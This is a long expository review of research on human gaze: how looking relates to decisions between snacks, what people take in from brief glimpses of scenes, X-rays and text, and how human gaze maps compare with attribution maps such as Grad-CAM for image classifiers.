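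1. The snacks appear, and the person takes 0.3 seconds to register them.
2. Evidence builds up at an average rate that depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The higher the ratings, the noisier the evidence. It makes no difference where the person looks.
3. The evidence reaches a bound, and the person has decided. At this moment, the eyes are equally likely to be on either snack.
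4. After a further delay, which averages about 0.35 seconds, the person looks at the chosen snack and keeps looking at it.
5. Meanwhile, the person prepares to press a key. For a typical student in the 2010 data, the press comes about 0.4 seconds after the decision.

Both delays vary from trial to trial, so the eyes reach the chosen snack before the key press on only some trials. On those trials the last look is at the chosen snack, and on the rest it is there half the time by chance. If the eyes get there before the key press on a fraction q of trials, people choose the snack they looked at last with probability q + (1 − q)/2. This would need to happen on only 42% of trials to produce the 71% in the snack experiment.

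The model reproduces the choices and response times in the 2010 data, along with the last-fixation bias and the gaze cascade. On any one trial, the model's gaze jumps suddenly to the chosen snack rather than drifting gradually towards it. The jumps come at different moments before the key press, so averaging them gives a smooth rise in gaze towards the chosen snack. The model also passes both tests that the aDDM failed, because once a person has decided, their eyes move to the chosen snack regardless of the ratings.

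If people's gaze is still shifting toward the chosen snack when they press the key, they should look at that snack more just after the key press than just before it. Zylberberg and colleagues compared the 200 milliseconds before the key press with the 200 milliseconds after it, and found that most people spent a larger share of the later period looking at the snack they had chosen. Looking at a snack after the key press could not have affected the choice, so at least some of this looking follows the decision.

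In these experiments, the rejected snack usually disappears as soon as the person answers, so the extra looking may also occur because participants learn to look at the one that will stay. Zylberberg and colleagues propose testing this by making the chosen snack disappear instead. They also suggest that people might look at a snack they have already chosen out of habit, because in daily life they have to see it to pick it up, even though a key press is enough in the experiment. People may also be looking forward to eating it or checking that they chose well.

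Reviewers objected that the delays in the model are too long. In monkeys that report a simple visual judgment with an eye movement, only about 100 milliseconds pass between the brain signal that marks the decision and the movement, so a delay of 350 milliseconds probably includes some further deciding. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that their estimates are somewhat long, and show that the main patterns hold across a range of eye-movement delays. However, the size of the effects depends on the delay, which they chose to match the size seen in the data. The model therefore explains the shape of the gaze cascade better than its size.

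Post-decision gaze might also explain conflicting findings about losses. According to Eum and colleagues, Armel and colleagues showed options one after another for fixed times and found that longer viewing, which usually makes people more likely to choose an option, could make them less likely to choose an unpleasant one. Eum and colleagues found no such reversal when people could look freely. If people look at whatever they have just chosen, then under free viewing they should look longer at the option they choose, for losses as well as gains. Eum and colleagues prefer other explanations, including that showing options one at a time discourages people from comparing them.

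### What post-decision gaze cannot explain

In the 2010 data, the probability of choosing a snack rises more steeply with the time spent looking at it than the model predicts. People therefore seem to look longer at the snack they will choose even before they have decided.

The length of the first look provides a more specific test. In the post-decision model, a long first look can predict the choice only if the person decides during that look. If the person goes on to look at the other snack, the length of the first look should not predict the choice. But in trials with two looks, people were more likely to choose the first snack if their first look was longer (p = 0.013), and the same was true in trials with three (p = 0.026). The link was not significant in trials with four looks (p = 0.72) or five (p = 0.96).

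This is fairly weak evidence that early gaze affects the choice. Neither result meets the p-value threshold of 0.0125 that a strict correction for four tests would require. The analysis accounted for the ratings, but a person who wanted the first snack more than usual that day might both look at it longer and choose it. The manipulation experiments are better evidence that gaze has an effect before the decision.

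The hidden-snack experiment also counts against a purely post-decision account. Hiding whichever snack people were not looking at raised the last-fixation bias from 71% to 83%. To produce that rise in the model, the eyes would have to win the race on 66% of trials instead of 42%, and the model doesn't explain why hiding a snack would do that. Perhaps people are keener to look back at the snack they have chosen when they can't see it. It seems at least as likely that they were still comparing the snacks and gave less weight to the hidden one.

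Zylberberg and colleagues also tested a model that combines the two accounts. In it, gaze affects the evidence as in the aDDM until the decision is made, and then the eyes move to the chosen snack. This model matched the last-fixation bias better than the aDDM did, but it still predicted too large a gap in looking time for choices that went against the ratings, and too weak a link between the first look and the choice. They conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the decision process and what follows it, although no model they tested captures the mixture correctly. This conclusion fits the manipulation experiments, in which looking time had a modest effect on choice and the imposed last look had very little.

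### Looking at what the task asks for

In most of these experiments, people chose the option they liked better, so the more valuable option was also the one they were trying to find. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated an option's value from its relevance to the goal in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*. Thirty-one hungry people chose between pairs of snacks, each visible only while they looked at it. In some blocks they picked the snack they wanted to eat, and in others the one they wanted to avoid.

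People looked longer at the snack they valued more when choosing which one to eat, and at the snack they valued less when choosing which one to avoid. In both cases, they tended to select the snack they had looked at longer. Another 32 people showed the same reversal when judging which of two circles contained more dots or which contained fewer.

This reversal could arise if people look at the item they have already selected, whether to eat or to avoid. To test this, Sepulveda and colleagues repeated the analysis without the last two looks of each trial. They removed two because the final look is usually at the selected item, which makes the one before it more likely to be at the other. The pattern did not change. The goal therefore seems to influence gaze before the last two looks, but this does not show whether the earlier looks helped people decide or reflected a preference they were already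 forming.

This result is a problem for anyone who uses looking time to measure liking. If a shopper has to put back one of two snacks because she can't afford both, she may look longer at the one she likes less. An analyst who didn't know the shopper was choosing which snack to put back would get her preference backwards.

Yang and Bhatia propose that looking at an option brings its attributes to mind, which could explain why looking affects choices and why the goal matters. Looking at the crisps might make the shopper think of salt and crunch, and those thoughts would then influence the decision. In three studies presented in July 2026, they tracked participants' eyes while the participants thought aloud, so that they could compare what people looked at with what came to mind. They report that gaze influences choice less when the desirability of the options and the person's goal are at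 odds, as they might be when someone has to reject one of two favourite snacks.

Their account would explain how gaze can matter even when people can see both options clearly. But people can also think of something before they look at it. A shopper who remembers how good the chocolate tasted last week may turn her eyes to it, and a record of her words and gaze would show the two together whether the look or the memory came first. Having to talk may also change how people choose, by slowing them down or making them look for reasons. The account would be easier to judge if researchers controlled where people looked and then examined which attributes they mentioned.

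### What a dwell-time record says about one choice

If a shopper looks at the crisps for 1.1 seconds and the chocolate for 0.8, looks at the crisps last, and buys them, an analyst can say that she spent more time looking at the snack she bought. Looking times also improve predictions of choices slightly. In the first experiment by Tavares and colleagues, the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) predicted 72.3% of choices correctly when it used the difference in looking time, compared with 68.4% for a model without gaze.

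Saying that she bought the crisps because she looked at them longer would be a much stronger claim. In the manipulation experiment, a similar advantage in looking time raised the probability of choosing one of two equally good lines from 50% to about 57%. If the extra looking turned nobody away from the favoured line, then of every 57 people who chose it, about 50 would have done so anyway. If the same holds for the shopper, and she liked both snacks equally, the odds are about seven to one that the extra looking did not decide her choice. With an effect of 2 to 4 points, as in the meta-analysis, those odds would be even higher.

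We can conclude even less from the last look, because she may have decided on the crisps a third of a second before her eyes reached them. The record would be the same if looking at them had led her to choose them. Leaving out the final looks reduces this problem but does not remove it, because she may have been leaning towards the crisps from the start. The shorter time on the chocolate also does not show that she gave it less thought, since she could have attended to it covertly or remembered it while looking at the crisps.

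## Judgments made without looking at every part: scenes, X-rays and text

The shopper had two packets to compare and could look at both. Researchers who use gaze to check a model more often record people judging a single photograph, X-ray or passage of text. People never look directly at most of it, so the gaze map omits whatever they take in from those parts.

### Scenes

People can tell what kind of place a photograph shows after seeing it for about a tenth of a second. Vision scientists call this quick grasp of the overall meaning the gist of a scene. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, describe two sources for it. One is the layout and colouring of the whole picture. People are less likely to confuse a desert with a waterfall than with a wheat field, because deserts look open and still while waterfalls look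 enclosed and full of movement. The other source is an object that identifies the place, such as a computer screen in an office. Layout is more informative for outdoor scenes, and objects are for indoor ones.

Layout has no single location, so no particular fixation could supply it. Rosenholtz's model of peripheral vision also preserves this sort of information. But gist can be vague. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, note that someone may be quite sure a scene contains an animal without knowing which animal it is or where it is.

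In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can answer a specific question about an image after a single glance. They took 960 questions about images from ten tests designed for AI models and reduced each to two possible answers. One hundred people each answered 240 questions online. The image stayed up either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too brief for an eye movement, or until the person moved on, typically after about two seconds. A pattern of visual noise then replaced it. Each person read the question before seeing the image in one part of the experiment and only afterwards in another.

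| Accuracy | Image shown for 80 ms | Image shown until the person moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before the image as well | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People who knew the question in advance scored 18.7 percentage points above that after a glimpse and 31 points above it when they could look around freely. So they kept about 60% of their advantage over guessing when they had no time to move their eyes.

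That share would be lower if people could guess some answers from the wording. AI models that received the questions without the images scored between 49% and 60%. If people could also score 55% without the images, the share would be about 53%. The share also depends on the question. On questions about small details in large photographs, people who knew the question scored 47.8% after a glimpse, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with time to look. When asked which of two captions fitted a picture, they scored 70.0% after a glimpse and 87.5% with time to look.

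These results don't show that people selectively attended to the relevant part of the image. Only people who knew the question could direct their attention to what mattered for answering it, but knowing the question raised accuracy after a glimpse by only 1.8 points (95% interval 0 to 3.7), compared with 5.2 points when people could take their time. So most of what people learned from a glimpse did not depend on knowing what to attend to. Attention also had very little time to move. In the pupil experiments by Naber and colleagues, covert attention took roughly 280 milliseconds to reach a new place, whereas here the image disappeared after 80 milliseconds. People may have attended to whatever stood out, or to the whole picture at once.

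Much of each image was also close to the point of gaze. The images were 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches wide, and Kang and colleagues asked people to sit 22 inches from the screen. For someone looking at the middle of an image from that distance, the left and right edges were 3.3° away in the smallest images, where sight is still fairly sharp, and 8.7° away in the largest. A photograph 21 inches wide would extend 25° to either side, and people might get much less from a glimpse of it.

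Accuracy did not fall as the images grew. When the question came after the glimpse, accuracy was 3.8 points higher for the largest images than for the smallest. Enlarging an image moves its details further from the point of gaze but also makes them bigger, and by the formula for sharpness given earlier, they should become easier to see overall. Comparing image sizes therefore can't show how far from the point of gaze people picked up useful information. A better test would keep the size constant and compare accuracy on questions about things near the middle and near the edge.

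A gaze map made from the glimpse trials would show a single spot, wherever the eyes happened to be when the image appeared, even though the viewers would have answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. When people look for longer, the map shows more places, but some of them did not help people answer. Müller and colleagues list several other things that draw the eyes.

- **The centre of the image.** People tend to look there even when what matters is elsewhere, a habit known as centre bias. An experiment that starts each trial with a mark in the middle of the screen adds to it.
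- **Faces.** They attract gaze whether or not they are relevant to the task.
- **Likely places that turn out to be empty.** Someone looking for a kettle may check the worktop and then find it on the stove. The worktop will be warm on the gaze map although it had nothing to do with the answer. (If there is no kettle anywhere, the same look does count, because it helped to rule one out.)

Researchers can subtract an average gaze map to remove centre bias, but this would also remove some relevant looking, because photographers usually put their subject in the middle. Researchers also can't rely on people to say which looks mattered. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody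 else would have looked.

### X-rays

Radiologists are experts with a definite task, but they don't provide a better standard, because experts look at less of an image than beginners do. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, cite reports that experts look directly at only 15 to 20% of an image on average.

The main explanation is that experts take in large areas at once, which researchers call holistic processing. A radiologist who has seen thousands of X-rays knows what normal anatomy looks like. On this account, she compares the whole image with that norm almost immediately, notices where it differs, and moves her eyes there to check. A beginner has to search piece by piece. Some versions limit the wide view to the first moments, while others extend it throughout the search.

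#### Evidence from brief displays

Radiologists can learn a good deal from an X-ray in a fifth of a second. Studies of this ability usually report d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells abnormal images from normal ones, with 0 meaning guessing. Raat and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Kundel and Nodine, in which radiologists scored 1.0 on chest X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds and 2.5 with free viewing. If half the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer, those scores correspond to 69% and 89% correct. Radiologists therefore kept roughly half of their above-chance accuracy in the brief view, a little less than viewers did in the experiment with photographs.

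Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, tested whether the ability to spot lesions at a glance depends on recognising the whole image. They showed chest X-rays, some upside down, to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. The students did no better than chance throughout. When the radiologists saw an image for 200 milliseconds, they did better than chance even if it was upside down, but much better if it was upright. When they saw it for 500 milliseconds, they improved only on the upright images.

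In a second experiment, a star first marked a spot, and participants judged whether the tissue there contained a nodule, a small round growth that may be cancerous. Turning the image upside down now made no difference. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that radiologists process whole X-rays holistically but can recognise a single nodule without doing so. Alternatively, the star may have given people a full second to point their eyes at the right place, so they no longer needed to see the rest of the image. The researchers also acknowledge that a drop in performance on upside-down images may only reflect unfamiliarity with the orientation.

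Distance from the point of gaze still affects what experts detect. Wu and Wolfe report that viewers shown chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds by Carmody and colleagues detected half as many nodules when the nodules lay 5° from the point of gaze. Sheridan and Reingold note that experts in the same research found some nodules as far as 15° away.

#### Evidence from restricted views

Experts do worse without a wide view, as we would expect if they rely on it. In studies that Sheridan and Reingold review, radiologists were more accurate when they saw a whole X-ray than when they saw it in six sections, one at a time. They also did better when a gaze-contingent display revealed a larger area around the point of gaze. When pathologists could choose their own magnification, experts spent more of their time zoomed out than less experienced pathologists did.

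A 2016 experiment by Litchfield and Donovan gave less support to the idea that the first glance tells experts where to search. Viewers saw a medical image for 250 milliseconds, then searched it through a window that showed only the area within 2.5° of their gaze. Neither experts nor novices were more accurate after this preview than after a meaningless pattern, and in some cases they did worse. Experts searched slightly more efficiently after the preview, but the difference was not statistically significant.

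Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts need the wide view throughout the search, for example to compare a suspicious spot with the tissue around it, and that the small window prevented this. This is plausible and fits the studies in which larger windows helped, but it conflicts with the simplest version of the account, in which an initial glance guides the rest of the search. Experts may also search efficiently because they know where abnormalities tend to occur, which would not require using peripheral vision especially well.

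Not all visual experts depend on a wide view. In *Layered Development of Visual Search Expertise in Architects*, Ivy, Guttman and colleagues (2026) had people search drawings for one shape that was out of perspective with the others. Expert architects found more targets than novices while making shorter eye movements, and restricting their view to a small window did not measurably reduce their accuracy. The study did not include radiologists, but it is a reason not to treat long eye movements as a general sign of expertise.

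#### Signs of disease with no location

Radiologists can sometimes sense that a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is abnormal without being able to say where. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments in which Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists distinguished abnormal from normal cases better than chance, but did no better than chance at marking the most suspicious spot on an outline of the breast.

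Radiologists did better than chance even with mammograms of the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Raat and colleagues put the d′ at about 0.6, equivalent to 62% correct. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been reported as normal, from women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists again did better than chance, even on mammograms with no visible sign of cancer.

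Raat and colleagues then tested whether this signal grows with viewing time. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second, while another 11 could look for as long as they liked but had to go by their first impression. The two groups showed no consistent difference in performance. This suggests that keeping the image in view longer adds little to the overall impression. It doesn't rule out that a thorough reading would do better, because the second group had instructions not to search for abnormalities.

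A gaze map can't represent an impression formed from the whole image. If the texture of the whole breast makes a radiologist suspicious, the map will still highlight the places she happened to look, and someone using it to check a model would wrongly conclude that the evidence was in those places.

#### Looking at a nodule and missing it

Researchers have also used gaze to work out why radiologists miss abnormalities. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine classified missed nodules in chest X-rays by how long the radiologist's eyes stayed within 2.8° of them.

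| Gaze within 2.8° of the missed nodule | Presumed reason for the miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search: the radiologist never looked there | about 30% |
| Less than 600 ms | Recognition: the nodule did not stand out from its background | about 25% |
| More than 600 ms | Decision: the radiologist noticed something but judged it harmless | about 45% |

So about 70% of the missed nodules would appear on a gaze map, many of them prominently. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* cites a study in which people spent an average of 3.1 seconds looking at each nodule that they looked at but missed. By contrast, people made most of their correct decisions to pass over healthy tissue within the first second.

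The reasons in the table are less certain than the times. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off will put some misses in the wrong row. People may also look at something without noticing it. 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a gorilla in a lung scan, despite looking at it for a third of a second on average.

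The first row has a different problem, because a radiologist can see a nodule without looking within 2.8° of it. If Carmody's viewers still found half as many nodules at 5°, a radiologist may have noticed one 4° from her nearest fixation and dismissed it. That error of judgment would appear in the table as a failure to look.

The proportions also vary with the task and the method of searching. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally thought that the three kinds of miss are about equally common. Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of images through the body. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that failures to look made up 60% of misses among radiologists who searched each CT image widely before moving on, but only 30% among those who kept their eyes on one area while scrolling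 through the stack. In a simulated flight through the colon, such failures were almost absent, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*.

Gaze can still reveal something missing from the radiologist's report. In one of the chest X-ray studies, radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they looked again with feedback on where they had looked longest. Wu and Wolfe caution that similar feedback has not always helped in other settings. But a long look at a place is a reason to examine it again, whatever the radiologist first decided about it.

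A radiologist's gaze map can differ from the evidence behind her report in two ways. It omits abnormalities she noticed in peripheral vision and anything she inferred from the image as a whole. It also includes healthy tissue that she checked and passed over, which is evidence if she concludes that the lungs are clear but not if she reports a nodule somewhere else.

Centre bias is harder to identify in chest X-rays than in photographs. *Seeing through experts' eyes* analysed 41 chest X-rays, each read by five radiologists, and found that gaze stayed longest in the central part of the image. The radiologists had good reason to look there, because that is where the lungs and heart are, but a general habit of looking at the middle would have produced much the same pattern of gaze.

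### Text

Of the three tasks, reading provides the clearest evidence that people use covert attention during the task. Experimenters can change letters that a reader's eyes have not yet reached and see whether the reader slows down.

In the 1970s, George McConkie and Keith Rayner developed a gaze-contingent display to measure how much text readers use around the point of gaze. A computer replaces all the letters outside a small window with others, and moves the window along with the reader's eyes. Experimenters widen the window until people read as quickly as they do with normal text. The window's size at that point is called the perceptual span. In a 1998 review, Rayner put the span for readers of English at three or four letters to the left of the point of gaze and 14 or 15 to the right. They can usually identify words only up to about seven or eight letters to the right. Further out, they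 mainly pick up the spaces, which show how long the coming words are.

The direction of reading can explain why the span is so lopsided, but eyesight alone can't, because the eye sees about equally well on both sides. When people who know both Hebrew and English read Hebrew, which runs from right to left, their span extends further to the left. When they read English, it extends further to the right. So readers attend covertly to the text they are about to reach, much as people attend to the target of any eye movement just before they make it.

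This attention gives them a head start on the next word. To measure it, experimenters replace a chosen word with different letters and place an invisible boundary in front of it. The computer restores the correct word during the saccade that crosses the boundary, so the reader rarely notices. Readers who could see the correct word from the start spend about 30 to 50 milliseconds less on it once they reach it, a substantial reduction given that a typical fixation in reading lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. Part of the time a tracker assigns to one word therefore went into reading the next.

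Readers skip about a third of the words in ordinary text without looking at them. They skip short words most often, and Rayner's review gives the following figures.

| Kind of word | How often readers look at it |
|---|---|
| Two or three letters long | about 25% of the time |
| Eight or more letters long | almost always |
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "not" | about 35% of the time |
| Content words, such as nouns and verbs | about 85% of the time |

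Common words and words that the context makes predictable are also easier to skip, but length matters more than either.

Readers usually understand the words they skip. Many of these words are predictable, so readers could be partly guessing. They must also take in some of the letters before deciding where to look next, because they skip a predictable word less often when an experimenter replaces it with the wrong letters. They don't always check that the word fits. Angele and Rayner found that readers often skipped an upcoming "the" even where the grammar ruled out an article. A gaze record therefore looks the same whether the reader identified a skipped word, guessed it or got it wrong.

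A gaze map of a text leaves out many short words that carry much of its meaning. Someone reading "The scan was not normal" may skip "not" and still understand the sentence. The map will then show attention to "scan" and "normal" but not to the word that reverses the meaning. Averaging over many readers would give "not" some weight, but probably much less than its effect on the meaning warrants.

Some words also get more weight on the map for reasons unrelated to the reader's judgment. People look longer at rare words because these take longer to recognise. If a restaurant review says that the bouillabaisse was bad, readers will probably spend more time on "bouillabaisse" than on "bad". Line breaks also add fixations on words that don't particularly interest the reader, because the eyes often land short of the start of a new line and need a second movement to reach it.

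A poor eye tracker also makes some words seem skipped when readers did look at them. In the comparison by Serrano-Carot and colleagues, readers had looked at about two-thirds of the rare words that they seemed to skip in the webcam data, assuming the laboratory tracker was right.

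## Comparing human gaze with explanations of machine decisions

To check a model's explanation against human gaze, researchers need an image that both people and the model have judged. The result can depend on how they make the gaze map, how they make the attribution map and how they score the match between the two.

### Finding out what a model relied on

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of the image raised the score of one label. According to Müller and colleagues, comparisons of these maps with human gaze most often use a method called Grad-CAM. It suits convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs.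 Grad-CAM uses these feature maps to produce the attribution map. The network that Müller and colleagues used had 2,048 feature maps, each 14 by 14 cells.

1. The researcher picks a label, such as "lighthouse".
2. For each feature map, the program calculates how much the label's score would change if the values in the map rose slightly. The average over all cells is that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together.
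4. It sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the places that count in favour of the label.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the image.

The map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. It contains only 196 separate values, although it looks smooth.

Occlusion is slower but easier to understand. The researcher covers a small patch of the image with a neutral colour, runs the model again and notes how far the label's score drops. Repeating this for every patch gives a map of the drops. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that covering one pixel at a time can take hours per image, so researchers usually cover larger patches. The hidden-snack experiment used the same logic when the experimenters took something out of view to see whether choices changed.

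A cold area on a gaze map means that people did not look there. A standard convolutional network processes the whole image, so a cold area on its attribution map means only that the area did not add to the score.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, allow a third kind of explanation. Developers can train them to write out their reasoning and give the image coordinates of the evidence for each step. The explanation is then a list of points in the model's output, so nobody has to calculate it from the model's inner workings.

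### From fixations to a gaze map

A fixation is a single point, so researchers replace it with a blurred spot, make the spot stronger for longer fixations, and add up the spots. Müller and colleagues used spots about 2° across, roughly the width of the fovea. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1° to allow for uncertainty about the location.

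The blur does not make up for the covert attention missing from the map. With a standard deviation of 1°, a place 5° from the point of gaze gets about four millionths of the weight at the centre of the spot. If a radiologist notices a nodule at that distance without looking at it, the nodule gets almost no weight on the map.

Researchers also choose which fixations to keep. Müller and colleagues dropped those shorter than 180 milliseconds, reasoning that fixations this brief help people orient themselves rather than identify things. They pooled everyone's fixations because many people made only one or a few per image.

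The starting position of the gaze also matters. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used recordings in which people looked at a cross in the upper left of the screen before the image appeared to its right, so their gaze did not start in the middle of the image. Some people named the object aloud as quickly as they could, while others typed an explanation of the label for someone with no prior knowledge, such as a young child. The researchers made separate gaze maps for the two tasks.

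### Scoring the match

Researchers use several scores, and each has its own value for maps that have nothing to do with each other.

| Score | What it measures | Value for unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dice overlap | How much of the hottest area the maps share, for example the hottest 5% of each | 0.05, if each map keeps 5% |
| Correlation | Whether the two maps rise and fall in the same places | 0 |
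| AUC | How often the attribution map is hotter at a place people looked at than at a randomly chosen place | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | How alike the maps are as probability distributions | Depends on how spread out they are |
| Bits per fixation | How much better a model's points predict fixations than an even spread over the image | About 0 |

The choice of similarity score can reverse a conclusion about which network best matches human gaze. Hwu, Skorheim and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, compared drivers' gaze in about 56,000 dashcam frames with attribution maps from three versions of a network. One had random settings, one had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and one had also learned to predict steering and speed. As the researchers expected, the match improved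 with training when they measured it by cosine similarity, which is related to correlation. But the network with random settings matched the drivers best on a score that compares only the ranking of the values. Hwu and colleagues suggest that ranking suits these attribution maps badly because they consist of faint outlines all over the frame, whereas gaze maps have a few concentrated spots.

A score also means little without a baseline. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared people's sequences of looks at 9,116 small photographs of objects with those of models that see only part of an image at a time and have to choose where to look next. One common measure is the distance between two sequences, so a lower score means a closer match. The best trained model scored 784. Staring at the centre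 for all twelve looks scored 702, better than the model, and staring at a corner scored 2,024. Without the centre baseline, 784 would look like a sign that the model had learned to look around as people do.

People differ in where they look, so no explanation can match all of them perfectly. A fair ceiling is the score one person's gaze gets when compared with other people's. Pan and colleagues instead compared each person's gaze sequence with itself, which guarantees a near-perfect ceiling and makes every model look worse than it would against a ceiling based on other people's gaze.

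### The same model against three human maps

Müller and colleagues tested whether the evaluation of a model depends on how researchers obtain the human map. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories by pressing keys. Twenty showed a single defining object (a lighthouse or windmill), 20 indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms), and 20 landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Everyone went through the photographs three times.

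1. **Spontaneous gaze.** People simply sorted the photographs while a tracker recorded their eyes.
2. **Gaze-pointing.** They sorted them again, this time deliberately looking at the parts that mattered most for the decision.
3. **Drawing.** After sorting each photograph once more, they used a mouse to draw an outline around the most relevant area.

The researchers compared the pooled maps with Grad-CAM maps from a network trained to classify scenes. They always used the map for the correct label, even if the network predicted a different one.

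| Score | Human map | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the hottest 5% | Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| | Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| | Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | Spontaneous gaze | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| | Gaze-pointing | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| | Drawing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The network and its attribution maps were the same in every row. For lighthouses and windmills, an evaluator who used drawings would find that the model's hottest area shared just over half its extent with the human one. An evaluator who used gaze would put the share at 40%. For landscapes, drawings gave the lowest overlap, about what two unrelated maps would produce, but also the highest correlation. (The differences in overlap for landscapes were not statistically significant.)

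On object photographs, drawings matched the model's Grad-CAM maps better than gaze did, mainly because people outlined little besides the lighthouse or windmill but also looked at boats and the middle of the picture. The maps usually highlighted the building, although they highlighted the lower part more, while people favoured the upper part. They also wrongly highlighted a car in a photograph of a lighthouse in a town and completely missed a lighthouse in the snow.

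The high correlations for drawings may partly reflect their size. Together, the drawn outlines covered 74% of the average indoor scene, whereas the fixations covered about 19%. Grad-CAM gave at least some weight to every part of the image, so it resembled a broad map more than a patchy one. Müller and colleagues doubt that size explains all of it, because gaze and drawings differed most in size for indoor scenes and landscapes, yet correlated more strongly with each other there than for objects.

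Neither kind of human map directly records what people used to identify the scene. Someone who outlines a lighthouse may have recognised the scene partly from the coastline but left the coastline out because it is not part of a lighthouse. For deserts, some people outlined all the sand and others an arbitrary patch. The fixations of all 25 people together covered only 23% of the average landscape, although landscapes are recognisable mostly from their overall layout and colouring. Müller and colleagues warn against using drawing's closer match to the model as a reason to treat it as the better standard, since the comparison is supposed to test for that match.

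Telling people to look at what mattered made surprisingly little difference. It clearly raised the overlap with the model only for indoor scenes, from 0.20 to 0.28. In an office, for instance, people may have deliberately looked at a printer after their eyes had gone to a person. But people always did the gaze-pointing task second, after they had seen the photographs, so familiarity may have contributed to the difference.

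Later looks also added little. When the researchers kept only the first fixation that met their criteria in each trial, average overlap between spontaneous gaze and the model rose from 0.24 to 0.26. Some later looks may have come after people had recognised the scene, while they were remembering which key to press.

The overlap between human gaze in the two tasks gives a rough human ceiling of 0.66 for objects, 0.54 for indoor scenes and 0.44 for landscapes. The model's overlap with spontaneous gaze was 61%, 37% and 30% of those values. The ceiling is high because it compares people with themselves on photographs they had seen before. Neither overlap score is corrected for centre bias.

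### Radiologists' gaze and chest X-rays

In 2021, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared a model's attribution maps with radiologists' gaze. Five radiologists had each dictated reports on the same 91 chest X-rays while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. To set a human ceiling, the researchers compared one radiologist's gaze map for each X-ray with the average map of the other four. They then compared the attribution maps with the same averages. As a baseline, they used an outline of the lungs and the area between them, which contained no information about disease.

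Chest X-rays have similar layouts, so radiologists tend to look in the same places. To correct for this, the researchers averaged all the gaze maps into one typical map. They then took each candidate map's correlation with the radiologists' gaze on the same X-ray and subtracted its correlation with the typical map.

| Map compared with the radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Corrected correlation |
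|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The lung outline scored as well as a trained radiologist by ordinary correlation, so that score mostly measured whether a map highlighted the lungs. The correction removed the outline's advantage. The network with attention gates, which let it give more weight to some parts of an image, scored higher than the other network only after the correction.

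Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues give the model too much credit when they conclude that, with centre bias taken into account, attribution maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's is. The corrected scores are nearly equal (0.343 − 0.314 for the attribution maps and 0.632 − 0.604 for the radiologists), but the radiologists' score was much higher before the correction. Both corrected scores are also close to zero, which means that even another radiologist's gaze resembled the gaze on the X-ray in question only slightly more than it resembled typical gaze on any X-ray. On a corrected version of AUC, the radiologists scored higher, at 0.558 against 0.529.

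The attribution maps that best matched radiologists' gaze gave equal weight to all 14 of the model's labels, including those for conditions the patient did not have. This makes sense if radiologists check for every abnormality before ruling it out. Agreement among radiologists and between radiologists and the model was higher on the 74 abnormal X-rays than on the 17 normal ones, because an abnormality draws attention to the same area.

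### Three image architectures in October 2026

The comparison by Stefani and colleagues includes newer results for chest X-rays, along with photographs of birds and faces. It covers three types of network: ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network; a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and calculates how they relate to one another; and Vision Mamba, which processes the patches in sequence and updates a running summary. The researchers trained the networks only to classify images, without gaze data.

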